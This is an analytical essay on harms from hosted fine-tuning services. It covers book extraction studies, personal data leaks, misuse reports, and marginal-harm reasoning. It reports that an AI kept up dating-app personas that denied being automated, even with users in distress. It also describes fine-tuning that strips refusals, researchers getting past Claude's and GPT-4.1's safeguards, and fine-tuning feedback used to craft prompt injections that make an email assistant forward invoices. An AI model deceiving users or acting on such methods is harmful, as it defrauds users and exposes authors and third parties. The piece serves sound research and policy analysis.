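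The provider screens a fine-tuning customer's training file and tests the finished model. A customer who only writes instructions avoids both checks, although the provider still receives the instructions with every request. Instructions are therefore usually easier for a customer who wants to deceive users about something lawful. Fine-tuning is more attractive if the customer expects someone to look for the instructions, or wants the model to do something it would otherwise refuse.

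Fine-tuning can also harm users unintentionally. An honest broker could train its assistant on old conversations in which human advisers on commission pushed the more expensive loan, much as the careless retailer used abusive transcripts. Borrowers would again pay £600 too much, and the broker might not find out until somebody compared their loans with the ones they could have had.

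## Harm to authors, people in the training data and other customers

Borrowers who overpay for a loan have used the broker's assistant, but a hostile fine-tuning job can also harm people and companies that may never have heard of the broker. These include novelists, people whose phone numbers once appeared on a web page, and companies that build on the same base model. They can be harmed even though training changes only the customer's private copy of the model, which the provider can delete at any time.

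Fine-tuning changes only the customer's copy of the weights, but that copy starts out with everything the base model learned, including material the provider trained it to withhold. If fine-tuning makes the copy reveal this material, it exposes what is inside the model that everyone else uses. Deleting the copy doesn't remove the material from the base model.

### Can fine-tuning bring back a book?

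Language models learn general patterns from their training text and also store some of the text itself. Researchers call this storage memorisation, and they call it extraction when somebody gets a model to reproduce the stored text. Providers train their models not to recite books at length, and some also filter the models' answers.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning undoes these precautions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through OpenAI's and Google's own services, and DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, through Tinker. They trained the models to expand a summary of a passage into a full passage in the author's style, roughly what a commercial writing assistant does. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books that were not in the training file, collected 100 answers for each passage and compared them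 with the real text.

The test books were 81 copyrighted works by 47 authors. For 30 of the books, the training file contained other books by the same author. For the other 51, it contained only books by Haruki Murakami, who wrote none of those 51.

Their main measure is coverage:

coverage = words of the book that fall inside a matching run of five or more words ÷ all the words in the book

Liu and colleagues remove any stretch of five or more words that was already in the prompt. A matching run of words then counts if it appears in any of the answers and anywhere in the book, even if the summary described a different passage. They also report the longest passage that a single answer reproduced exactly.

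Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.36%, and its longest exact passage from any of the books was 26 words. Afterwards, the three models averaged 35.24% on books by the author they had trained on and 48.54% on the books by other authors. These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

| Book | Books in the training file | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest exact passage before | Longest exact passage after | Exact passages over 20 words, after |
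|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | Murakami's | 7.86% | 91.88% | 11 words | 394 words | 249 |
| *The Hunger Games* | Murakami's | 9.79% | 79.15% | 15 words | 467 words | 485 |
| *Never Let Me Go* | Others by Kazuo Ishiguro | 8.37% | 60.81% | 12 words | 225 words | 117 |
| *Beach Read* | Murakami's | 7.18% | 37.98% | 13 words | 17 words | 0 |
| *On Beauty* | Others by Zadie Smith | 4.67% | 25.30% | 16 words | 19 words | 0 |

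Liu and colleagues argue that training on Murakami can bring out *The Hunger Games* because the text was already in the model, and practice at producing real literary prose makes it easier to retrieve. Several of their experiments support this. When they paired training and test authors at random, other authors worked about as well as Murakami, and so did Virginia Woolf, whose novels are out of copyright. Stories written by a language model worked much less well. After training on them, GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was 19.4%, compared with 72.25% after training on Murakami, and its longest exact passage was 18 words instead of 425.

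They also examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta published both with and without the training that makes it follow instructions. Coverage reached 92% without that training and between 10.5% and 24.5% with it. Fine-tuning the instruction-trained versions raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%. This suggests that instruction training had hidden the text without erasing it, much as refusals seem to hide abilities that a model still has.

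### Five matching words

In September, Cooper (2026), a specialist in memorisation, published a severe critique of the coverage figures. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* argues that they were measured in an invalid way. Cooper had raised some objections privately before Liu and colleagues released their paper, and went public after people considering copyright lawsuits asked whether they could cite it.

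The main objection is that a five-word match is too short to show memorisation. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they say a model has memorised a text, because shorter matches happen by chance. "On the other side of" is five words long, and most writers will use it sooner or later. If it occurs 40 times in a novel and once in the model's answers, it adds 200 words to the coverage. The models had many chances to produce such phrases, because they wrote about 100 times as much text as each book contains.

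Cooper found 24 combinations of book and model, out of 243, in which coverage was between 20% and 51% but no single answer reproduced more than 20 words in a row of the passage it was meant to write. *Beach Read* and *On Beauty* show the same pattern in the table above.

The summaries are another problem, because they can lead a model to reproduce a novel's wording without having seen it. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "Anna and Peter walked back along the harbour", and the summary says that Anna, with her brother Peter, decides to walk back to town along the harbour. A model could easily write the original sentence from that summary. The trimming would not remove this eight-word match, because the summary and the sentence have no five-word run in common. The risk is greater for GPT-4o because, according to Cooper, the published code instructed the model to use every sentence of the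 summary in order.

Running the same procedure on books published after the provider trained the model would show how much these effects matter. The model can't have memorised those books, so any coverage it scored would be error. Cooper notes that Liu and colleagues did not do this. Their experiment with invented stories changed the training data, but the test book was still one the models had probably seen. Cooper also objects to their describing the result as "near-zero extraction", because 19.4% on the same measure can't count as almost nothing in one experiment and as a fifth of a book in another.

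A revised version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* addresses some of the critique, although it does not cite it, and Liu and colleagues may have planned the changes anyway. It reports coverage for different match lengths, which Cooper had found missing, and estimates how much coverage arises by chance. When Liu and colleagues compared two unrelated books, one "covered" 0.90% of the other. When they compared a book with the models' answers about an unrelated book, average coverage was 11.10%.

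This is a useful correction. If it applies equally to every book, then about 11 points of the 35.24% average are coincidence, and most of the rest needs another explanation. But it doesn't explain the summaries, because the models were answering prompts about a different book, with different characters and events, and Anna and Peter would not have been in those prompts.

Liu and colleagues measured in four ways how much each summary overlapped with its passage, and compared this with the longest exact match that the passage produced. Over 73,170 combinations of passage and model, no correlation was stronger than 0.09, so summaries that gave away more of the passage did not produce noticeably longer matches. This is good evidence about the long matches, which Cooper already accepts as genuine. It is much weaker evidence about the five-word matches that the objection concerns, since a summary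 could supply many short phrases without affecting the longest match.

### What is left after the critique

Nobody disputes the long passages, because a model does not write 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games* by luck or by rearranging a summary. Cooper's stricter standard can also be applied to Liu and colleagues' results, book by book. After training on Murakami alone, GPT-4o reproduced at least one passage of 37 words or more from 41 of the 51 books by other authors, and a passage of more than 100 words from 27 of them. Before fine-tuning, it had not reproduced a passage of even 37 words from any of the 51.

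A customer can use a hosted service to get long stretches of copyrighted books that the ordinary model would not recite when given the same summaries, even if the training file contains nothing by the books' authors. The customer can therefore damage more than their own copy of the model. The claim that fine-tuned models reproduce up to 85–90% of a book is unproven, because nobody knows how much of that coverage is error. But it would be a mistake to assume the true figure is small, because GPT-4o produced 249 separate exact passages of more than 20 words from *Coraline*.

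Even the long passages would not give a reader the book, because they come out in fragments mixed with text the author never wrote. Cooper points out that somebody would need the original to put the fragments in order. That person would also need it to write the summaries, and someone who already owns the novel has little use for the extracted text.

Liu and colleagues did not report their costs in the version that Cooper reviewed. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o answers for all 81 books cost about $11,500, even with OpenAI's discount for large batches, and that the fine-tuning cost around $300. The answers therefore cost roughly $140 a book for one of three models, far more than a paperback. The estimate covers the whole experiment, with its 100 answers per passage. Somebody who wanted a single chapter, or who stopped after finding one long passage to show to a journalist, would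 pay much less, so the cost is more of an obstacle to piracy than to other uses.

### Getting the book without fine-tuning

An author might reasonably care more about whether fine-tuning makes it easier to extract a book than about whether it can extract one at all. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to extract books from four commercial models without fine-tuning them. This is the main point of comparison, and its co-author Cooper is the same researcher who criticised the fine-tuning study. The researchers needed only the first sentence or two of each book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied with the request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to get round their safeguards.

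Ahmed and colleagues counted only long stretches of nearly exact text. In their best run for each model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude, 76.8% from Gemini, 70.3% from Grok and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which stopped at the end of the first chapter. In most of their experiments on 11 copyrighted books, they recovered 10% or less of the book, but Claude produced two of those books almost in full.

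This result is more useful to a reader who wants a free copy than anything Liu and colleagues obtained, because the text comes out in order and the reader doesn't need the book beforehand. If the harm to an author is a lost sale, the ordinary product was at least as dangerous as the fine-tuning service for the few books that a model has memorised very thoroughly.

Fine-tuning may make it possible to extract text from more books, though only in pieces. Ahmed and colleagues recovered little from most of the titles they tried without fine-tuning, whereas Liu and colleagues, with it, got passages of more than 100 words from over half of their 51. The comparison is loose, because the two teams counted different things, had only one model in common (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and tested different books, with Ahmed and colleagues choosing ones they expected models to have memorised.

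Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application, though Ahmed and colleagues do not say this was because of their findings. After the 90 days, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

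### What an author loses

An author can lose credit for their work as well as sales. Suppose an honest company fine-tunes a model to help people write fiction, and a user asks it for a scene in a prison. The model outputs 80 words from a living novelist's work, and the user, assuming the model made them up, puts them in their own book. The novelist's words are now circulating under another name, and the user may be accused of plagiarism without having done anything wrong.

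Liu and colleagues found that, of the passages of more than 20 words that GPT-4o reproduced exactly, 39.9% came from a different part of the book from the one the prompt described. For *Midnight's Children*, 23 different prompts produced the same passage. Users therefore can't prevent copying by avoiding scenes they recognise, because the model may respond to a similar theme with text they didn't ask for and have never read.

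Nobody acts maliciously in this case, and it harms the company's users as well as the novelist. A hostile customer would have less reason to do the same thing on purpose, because piracy sites already offer whole books. Of the 81 titles in the experiment, 80 were in at least one of two well-known pirated collections. The customers with the best reasons to extract text may be people who want to prove that the model contains it.

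This makes the author's position different from the retired teacher's in the bank example. If an author is wronged by a model holding their book, the provider committed that wrong when it copied the book to train the model, before the customer arrived. The customer's fine-tuning reveals that copying, which may help the author. It harms the author only if someone then publishes the passages or reads them instead of the book.

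### People whose details are in the training data

The training text for a large language model includes personal details as well as books, usually without the consent of the people concerned. Cooper describes earlier work with Nasr, Rando, Tramèr and others, published in 2025, in which Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service. The altered model then reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles that OpenAI had used in training. In the Janus study, Chen and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could also recover personal details. Both findings concern the models of their time and do not show how often fine-tuning would recover training data on current services.

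Copying a newspaper article may harm its publisher, but a single line from it might do much more harm to the person it describes, for instance by giving the street where a woman lives after leaving a violent husband. Cooper's 37-word standard is a good rule for deciding whether a model has memorised a novel, but it does not carry over to personal data, because an address or phone number is far shorter than that and one correct line is enough to do the full damage.

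For personal details, a better test is whether anyone could have guessed the answer. A British mobile number has nine digits after the "07", so a random guess has a one in a billion chance of being right. If a model produced correct numbers for just two people out of 1,000, chance would not explain it, although the tester would still have to check that the numbers weren't in the training file. Most of the email addresses that Pelrine and colleagues got from GPT-4 fail this test because someone could have guessed them.

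The harm from leaking a personal detail depends on where else it can be found. If a phone number is on the first page of search results, the model reveals nothing new. The harm is greater if the owner has had the number taken down from the web, because the model still holds it. The owner has no practical way to find out that the model has their number, that a customer has fine-tuned a copy, or that the copy gave the number to somebody.

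Malicious customers are a more credible threat to people whose personal details are in the training data than to novelists. Stalkers and fraudsters want the kind of details that providers train models to withhold, and unlike a pirated novel, those details may not be available elsewhere. But none of these studies traced a recovered detail to the person it belonged to, so they don't document this harm, though it is plausible.

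Deleting the customer's fine-tuned copy is also a poor remedy. It is worth doing because it stops that customer from asking again, but the next customer starts from the same base model, which still contains the details. Until the provider removes them from the base model or trains a new one without them, it can only try to block them in the output.

Google's service gives some idea of how well such a filter works for books. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Gemini often returned an empty answer with a notice naming the book it had been about to recite. For seven of the ten books they list as examples, Gemini's longest recited passage was shorter than GPT-4o's. For *The Hunger Games*, it was 76 words, against 467 for GPT-4o. The filter may have caused this, but the two models could also differ in what they memorised, and Gemini still recited 445 consecutive words of *Sapiens*, another of the ten.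 Personal details would be harder to filter, since a phone number looks much the same whether it belongs to a business or to someone in hiding.

### Companies that build on the same model

The provider's other customers use the same base model but not one another's training data. A hostile customer's training does not change the model the others use, but it may teach the attacker something about that model.

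Fine-tuning services tell customers how training is going so that they can judge whether it is working. Labunets and colleagues reported in 2025 that this information could help someone carry out prompt injection attacks on applications built on the unmodified model. For example, an accountancy firm might use the base model to sort its email, and an attacker might want to send the firm a message that makes the model forward confidential invoices. The attacker could use a fine-tuning account to work out which message is likely to succeed. The attack would harm the firm and the clients whose invoices leak, even if none of them had ever used the fine-tuning service.

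In this kind of attack, the copy that the attacker trains might never produce a harmful answer. The training file could be unremarkable and the harmfulness score zero, so neither of the provider's usual checks would flag the attack. The victims would see only that an email assistant had misbehaved.

The provider could respond by telling customers less about their training. Honest customers would then have to pay for more trial runs, because they couldn't see whether their models were improving. A provider could reasonably accept that cost if the information really helps attackers, which depends on whether they could find equally good messages by testing them on the public model. Anyone can run such tests, but each one reveals less than the training information does, and a watchful provider may notice the pattern.

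A leak between two customers would be a different problem. In many fine-tuning jobs, including the ones Liu and colleagues ran on Tinker, training produces an adapter instead of rewriting the whole model. An adapter is a small set of additional numbers that modifies how the large model behaves. A provider can keep one large model in memory and switch adapters as requests arrive from different customers. This is cheaper than running a full copy for each customer, but it means their requests may pass through the same machines.

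If the system applied the wrong adapter, a law firm's client might get answers in the style of a video game character. If a fault in the provider's platform gave one customer access to another's training file, it could expose ten years of a retailer's customer-service transcripts, with names, addresses and complaints. The retailer's shoppers would have the most to fear, and the retailer would have to tell them. This would be an ordinary security breach, and fine-tuning would matter only because it is why the provider had the file. A hostile customer might look for such a fault, but having an account would help them more than training a model.

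Precautions also inconvenience other customers. A writing tool that returns an empty answer whenever a scene comes too close to a famous book irritates the people who pay for it, and its maker cannot adjust the provider's filter. Hostile customers are only partly to blame, because the filter would be necessary anyway if, as Ahmed and colleagues found, the unmodified Gemini reproduces most of a Harry Potter novel on request.

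### What the provider stands to lose

In these cases, the provider risks more than the loss of refusals in one copy of its model. It treats the contents of its training data as a trade secret, and none of the three companies whose models Liu and colleagues tested has published a full list of them. Through extraction, a rival might learn which sources were worth buying, and an author might learn that their book is in the data.

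Liu and colleagues used their results in this way. They searched two very large collections of web text for the longest passages they had extracted, to see whether the models could have learned them from quotations on websites. About 90% of the passages of more than 150 words were missing, but only about 13% were when they ignored differences in capitals and punctuation. The second figure is safer to rely on, and it leaves open that the models learned many of these passages from the web. More popular books were also better memorised, which fits with learning from websites that quote them. Liu and colleagues call their findings "strong circumstantial evidence" that some models trained on complete pirated copies. "Suggestive" would be more accurate, but a company that had said nothing about its sources would still have to answer questions about the findings.

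The provider's copyright defence is also at risk. In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models keep no copies of their training material, and Google said something similar. In two American cases decided in 2025, against Anthropic and Meta, the courts accepted that training on books could be fair use, a defence to copyright claims. Ahmed and colleagues note that in both cases the courts remarked that the authors had not produced compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works. A fine-tuned copy that recites 400 words of a novel is such evidence, and it weakens the argument that the provider's safeguards prevent its models from reproducing the text.

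This is also a better way to frame the provider than training a model to be abusive. The training file could consist of Virginia Woolf's novels, which break no rule, and nobody could say that the customer had put the recited passages into the model. The provider could reply that no ordinary user would see the passages. That is a fair point about the risk to authors, but it doesn't explain how the passages got into the model.

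It is harder to say that the provider has been wronged. If it claimed that its model stores no training text, the extracted passages undermine that claim, but the customer did not put them in the model. If the customer broke the usage policy to obtain them, the provider can complain about the breach and has suffered a financial loss, possibly a large one. Most of that loss comes from the model having memorized the passages.

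This holds only as far as the finding is true, which is one reason Cooper's critique matters to both sides. A bad measurement harms a provider that is accused of having a model that holds 90% of a novel when the real figure might be half that. It also harms an author who bases a lawsuit on the figure and sees the provider's expert discredit it in court. A claim based only on the long passages would have been smaller but much harder to rebut.

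## What recorded cases show, and whether the service made a difference

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who played the part of a malicious customer, or from invented examples such as the loan broker. Companies that run hosted models also publish accounts of real misuse. Three recent ones are OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Together they contain more than 50 case studies, none of which describes a customer who fine-tuned a hosted model and then used it to do harm.

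The people in these cases relied on prompting. They typed requests into ChatGPT or Claude, or wrote software to send the requests, and shaped the answers with written instructions. Fine-tuning comes up in Anthropic's report mainly because rival AI companies trained their own models on Claude's answers.

### Who was hurt

The clearest case of harm to a customer's own users is a network of more than 20 dating apps that a studio in China built with Claude's help and advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found Claude running more than 4,700 invented personas that talked to at least 25,000 people. About three in four profiles were AI. Gig workers ran the rest and handled the video calls, which persuaded users that the other profiles were real too. Users bought coins to keep the conversations going.

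The studio instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled, even when users mentioned serious illness or acute distress. Because written instructions were enough to produce this behavior, the studio had little reason to pay for fine-tuning. Nobody could have detected the fraud from a single conversation, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app.

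Other cases involve strangers. OpenAI describes a fake dating agency, very likely run from Cambodia, that advertised to young men in Indonesia. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist passed them on to scammers, who charged them for a series of "missions" and then demanded a larger payment. OpenAI thinks the scheme was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and it could not check their figures. OpenAI also converts one demand of 20.5 million rupiah to $12,000, but at recent exchange rates the correct figure is roughly $1,200.

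There is better evidence for a second scheme, in which scammers posed as law firms that could recover money people had lost to earlier scams. The FBI and at least one impersonated firm issued public warnings, and the FBI said elderly people were particularly at risk. The impersonated lawyers are victims too, like the bank in the retired teacher's case.

Victims of the political propaganda are harder to find, and most of it attracted few real readers. One user with links to a Russian propaganda network generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and six of them appeared on six different X accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. The same model wrote both tweets in one batch, so the difference in views probably came from the accounts, and a better-trained model would have done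 little to get the second tweet more views.

The case that could affect the most people comes from Mali, where a consultant used Claude to do most of the engineering for a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The platform can write a dossier on any phone number without requiring a court order. Anthropic closed the account, which stopped further design work but did not affect the finished platform, because it runs on local computers with a local language model.

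Some of the victims were Anthropic's own customers. A French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, using only API keys (the codes that let a customer's software use a model) stolen from Anthropic's customers. The attacker got inside at least 14 organisations and built a search tool for looking up people linked to a political movement. The owner of a stolen key pays for the thief's requests, and the provider's records attribute those requests to the owner. A provider that traced a hostile fine-tuning job to an account would therefore have to rule out theft before calling the customer malicious.

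The provider is most clearly the victim where rivals copied its model. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of collecting Claude's answers, largely through fraudulent accounts, to train their own models. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. These claims should be treated as accusations, because Anthropic competes with the companies and relies mainly on its own records. If the accusations are true, the companies reduced Anthropic's technical lead by training on Claude's answers. But they were training their own models, and did not use a fine-tuning service to alter Claude.

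The rivals' users could also be harmed. Anthropic says that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days while its customers believed Kimi was answering. One engineer's requests contained working login details for several large companies.

### Why the silence proves little

The 40 or so cases in Anthropic's report are almost no evidence of whether a fine-tuning service made a difference, because the report is very unlikely to have included a customer's fine-tuned Claude. The only Claude model that Amazon lets customers fine-tune is the old Claude 3 Haiku.

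That leaves the 14 case studies in OpenAI's two reports. Suppose they were a random sample of serious misuse, and that one serious case in five involved a fine-tuned model. The chance that none of the 14 would do so is:

0.8^14 ≈ 4%

If only one case in 20 involved a fine-tuned model, the chance would be:

0.95^14 ≈ 49%

OpenAI's silence is some evidence that the people it catches don't commonly use fine-tuning, but they could still be using it occasionally.

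The cases are not a random sample, however. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found, not typical misuse, and OpenAI calls its evidence about users linked to the Chinese government a limited snapshot. A company that sells fine-tuning also has a commercial reason not to publicise abuse of the service, though both companies do publish embarrassing things. Anthropic, for instance, admits that its safeguards did not refuse many requests for surveillance software.

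A greater difficulty is that providers may not notice this kind of abuse. In one of Anthropic's cases, its safety filter blocked a request about making a virus more transmissible, and the investigation that followed found a platform for evading its controls. A customer who has trained a model to stop refusing removes refusals as a warning sign, although the provider can still run separate filters. The dishonest loan broker would be even harder to detect, because the borrowers ask ordinary questions and the assistant replies politely. Successful abuse of fine-tuning would then be missing from the reports because no one had detected it.

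A simpler explanation is that most of these people did not need to remove a model's refusals, because it already accepted their requests. According to OpenAI, scammers mostly asked ChatGPT for simple things such as translations, and a model would not normally refuse to translate a friendly message.

### Two cases closer to fine-tuning

AI Dungeon is a game in which the player types what a character does and a language model continues the story. In 2021 it ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, apparently in a version adapted to the game, though OpenAI did not yet sell fine-tuning as a self-serve product. That spring, OpenAI found that some players were using the game to write sexual scenes involving children, and it told Latitude, the game's maker, to act. Latitude hurriedly added a filter, which reportedly flagged harmless text such as a mention of an eight-year-old laptop. Players were also angry to learn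 that staff might read their private stories.

The misuse came from Latitude's players, so Latitude itself was not a malicious customer. The stories were fiction, and it is hard to name anyone they injured. Ordinary players had the clearest complaint, because they lost some privacy and had harmless stories interrupted. OpenAI suffered some bad publicity, and it lost some business when Latitude later moved much of the game to other suppliers' models.

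Civitai is a website where people share image-generating models and small add-ons for them, which they can train on the site or elsewhere. Some add-ons let a model draw a particular real person, and people used them to make sexual images of women without their consent. The training contributed directly to the harm, because a model can't draw a private individual who wasn't in its training data until somebody supplies photographs of her, and the usual method was to train on a small set of them.

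In May 2025, Civitai's card processor stopped handling its payments, and Civitai banned models of real people. Losing the processor comes closest to the drastic loss that Huang and colleagues predict for providers. But the processor objected to adult content in general, much of which didn't depict real people, so the whole loss can't be attributed to customers who made images of women without their consent.

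| Case | Did a hosted service do the tuning? | Who was harmed | What the provider lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating apps, 2026 | No, the studio used written instructions | Users who believed they were talking to real people, especially those who paid | Nothing reported beyond the work of investigating |
| Fake dating agency, 2026 report | No | Men in Indonesia, possibly hundreds a month | Nothing reported |
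| Fake law firms, 2026 report | No | People who had already been defrauded, and the impersonated lawyers | Nothing reported |
| Surveillance platform in Mali, 2026 | No | Potentially anyone with a Malian SIM card | Nothing reported |
| Attacks with stolen keys, 2026 | No | The organisations, people in the stolen data and the owners of the keys | Nothing reported |
| Copying of Claude, 2026 | No, rivals trained their own models | Anthropic, and people whose conversations the rivals passed on | Part of its technical lead, if the accusation is right |
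| AI Dungeon, 2021 | Apparently, but before the self-serve product | Players whose privacy suffered; no identified victim of the stories | Some reputation and some of a customer's business |
| Civitai, to 2025 | Sometimes; users also trained add-ons elsewhere | People depicted without consent | Card payments |

The table contains no case in which a customer used a language-model fine-tuning service to hurt an identifiable person. In the one case where fine-tuning clearly contributed to injury, which involved Civitai, the models generated images and their weights were already public. Someone with a good graphics card could have trained the same add-on at home, so it isn't obvious how much of the harm Civitai added.

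### Harm with the service minus harm without it

The usual way to measure that contribution is marginal harm:

marginal harm = harm done with the service − harm that would have been done without it

Suppose a fraudster fine-tunes a hosted model to write in a bank's name and cheats 50 people of £4,000 each, £200,000 in total. If nobody had sold fine-tuning, there is a 70% chance that he would have trained an open-weight model himself and cheated 45 people, a 20% chance that he would have written his own messages and cheated 30, and a 10% chance that he would have given up.

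expected victims without the service = 0.7 × 45 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 37.5

marginal harm = (50 − 37.5) × £4,000 = £50,000

On these invented numbers, closing the service would have prevented a quarter of the losses.

The marginal harm can also be negative. Suppose the provider notices the fraud after 20 victims and deletes the model, and the fraudster gives up. The marginal harm is then (20 − 37.5) × £4,000, or −£70,000, because the service drew him to a provider that could stop him. If he instead moves to an open-weight model and cheats another 30 people, the total returns to 50 victims and the marginal harm to £50,000.

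Which version is more realistic depends on what people do after a ban. In one discouraging example from Anthropic's investigation of the virus research, the operator of the evasion platform was back within days, and its developer also arranged for more permissive models from other companies to handle requests that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic uses a similar-sounding idea, "uplift", for how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than with no AI at all. That comparison is sensible for studying AI's effect on crime, but it overstates what any single product adds. Without Claude, the dating-app studio might have used another company's model, as it already did for some other tasks. The comparison also would not show what fine-tuning adds to prompting.

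Marginal harm can also mislead when several companies sell the same thing. Suppose a fraudster would cheat 50 people if he could use either of two fine-tuning services, and 30 if he could use neither. Closing one service saves nobody, because he uses the other, so each company can truthfully say that its marginal harm is zero. Closing both saves 20 people. A regulator assessing the whole industry would therefore get a different answer from a company assessing only itself.

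Marginal harm does not settle who has been wronged. A getaway driver can't excuse himself by pointing out that the robbers knew another driver. Likewise, the retired teacher was defrauded even if the fraudster would have reached her some other way, and the provider may still have a duty to her. Marginal harm is therefore a poor guide to who should compensate her, though it is more useful for judging whether closing or restricting a service would protect anyone.

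### Do open-weight models make the service irrelevant?

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a six-step framework for judging how much open-weight models add to existing risk. An analyst identifies a specific threat, works out how serious it already was, lists the existing defences, looks for evidence that the new technology adds risk, asks how easily people could defend against that extra risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

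The same steps work for a hosted service, with open-weight models now part of what already exists. For the bank fraud, they go as follows:

1. The threat is a customer who trains a hosted model to impersonate a bank and sends its messages to pensioners.
2. This kind of fraud existed long before AI. OpenAI notes that swindlers were using letters and telegrams in the nineteenth century. Today's fraudster can also use an ordinary chatbot or fine-tune an open-weight model.
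3. Spam filters, banks' checks on payments and public warnings work against the fraud whichever model wrote the message.
4. There is no public evidence from real cases that hosted fine-tuning increases the number of victims.
5. The provider can keep records and delete the model.
6. The main uncertainty is what the fraudster would have done otherwise.

This argument is strong in cases of ordinary fraud. Several actors in the reports were already running models of their own. Chinese officials' "cyber special operations" used locally installed copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese models, according to documents that one participant asked ChatGPT to edit. In October 2025 the same user asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead without it, so the refusal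 prevented little harm. The campaign also achieved very little, since the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit view counts.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported no evidence that its models had given cyber attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic expressed more concern in its September 2026 report, which describes individuals running attacks that would previously have needed a team of skilled people. The difference may reflect newer models as well as different cases. Anthropic's report is evidence that AI in general has become more useful to attackers, but it doesn't establish whether they needed a hosted model or a fine-tuned one.

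### Three replies

One reply is that hosted models are stronger than open ones, at least for a time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. By late 2025 its estimate was about three months on average. If a new hosted model let fraudsters steal an extra £1 million a month until open models caught up, a year's lag would cost the public £12 million and a three-month lag £3 million. The extra losses would begin again with the next hosted model.

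This applies only if customers can fine-tune a provider's latest model, which they often can't. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini date from April 2025, so even with a lag of a year, open models should have matched them by now. Google's newer Gemini 3.5 Flash is a possible exception. The lag also varies by skill, so open models might be nearly as good at writing fraudulent emails but much worse at finding software flaws.

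Many of the people Anthropic banned had created false accounts, disguised their location and used stolen keys to reach its models, though they could have downloaded an open model without doing any of this. One criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. People who go to this much trouble presumably think they are getting something better. This is reasonable evidence that hosted models are not interchangeable with open ones, but all of these people wanted to use the models as the company sells them, not to retrain them.

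Open models may also be more capable because of hosted ones. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, and Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's answers to help train three recent versions. If so, some of what criminals could do without Anthropic's service still depends on Anthropic's work. This makes it harder to judge how much difference AI companies as a whole make to criminals, but not how much a fine-tuning service makes, because it played no part in the alleged copying.

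The second reply is that a hosted service is easier to use. Training an open-weight model at home takes equipment and some technical skill. Some of the scammers OpenAI caught in Cambodia needed help just connecting their software to its models, and people like this might well give up if they had to train a model themselves. But they would probably not use a fine-tuning service either, since they were managing with ordinary ChatGPT. Services such as Tinker also let customers fine-tune open-weight models on hosted machines, so much of the convenience would still be available if the makers of closed models stopped selling fine-tuning.

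The third reply is that a famous provider's name may make people trust a customer's product. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group in Anthropic's report sold cheap access to "Claude", secretly sent the buyers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. The buyers were harmed because they trusted the name. But the group didn't need Claude itself, let alone a fine-tuned copy, to exploit that trust, so closing every fine-tuning service would not have stopped them.

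These replies are strongest when a moderately skilled customer wants something that written instructions can't deliver and the hosted model is better than any open one. Such customers could exist, and a few of them could do serious damage if the model had dangerous abilities. Adequate open models already exist for ordinary fraud, so the replies give much less reason to think the service makes a difference there.

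### What would settle it

Providers could answer part of the question by publishing figures they probably already have on how many fine-tuned models they have shut down for abuse, out of how many in use. They could also say how they found each one and whether anyone was hurt. Ten shutdowns among hundreds of thousands of models would mean something quite different from ten among 50 that the provider had examined closely. Providers would also need to say whether the customers behind those models had first tried to get what they wanted by prompting.

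Companies already share some information about where banned customers go. A tip from OpenAI about a user who had returned after a ban led Anthropic to a political propaganda operation in Kenya that was using Claude. If companies tracked more banned customers, they could replace the invented 70% in the fraud example with a real estimate.

An experiment could measure what the tools themselves contribute. Researchers could ask teams to write mock scam messages with an ordinary hosted model, a fine-tuned hosted model or a fine-tuned open one, then send the messages to volunteers who had agreed to receive them at an unspecified time. The study would need about 8,000 people in each group to distinguish reliably between a 5% and a 6% response rate, so a small trial that found no difference could have missed a real one.

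OpenAI's gradual withdrawal from fine-tuning offers another test. If the service had been adding much harm, abuse linked to fine-tuned models should fall, without an equal rise on Google's service, on Tinker or among people who train open models themselves. OpenAI's public reports already contain no such cases, so only its unpublished records could show a fall.

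## Who answers for the harm in contract and in law

The retired teacher who lost £4,000 will struggle to recover it from the fraudster, who has probably vanished. The provider is easier to find and has more money. If Huang and colleagues are right that hosting prevents a provider from denying liability, suing the provider is her better option.

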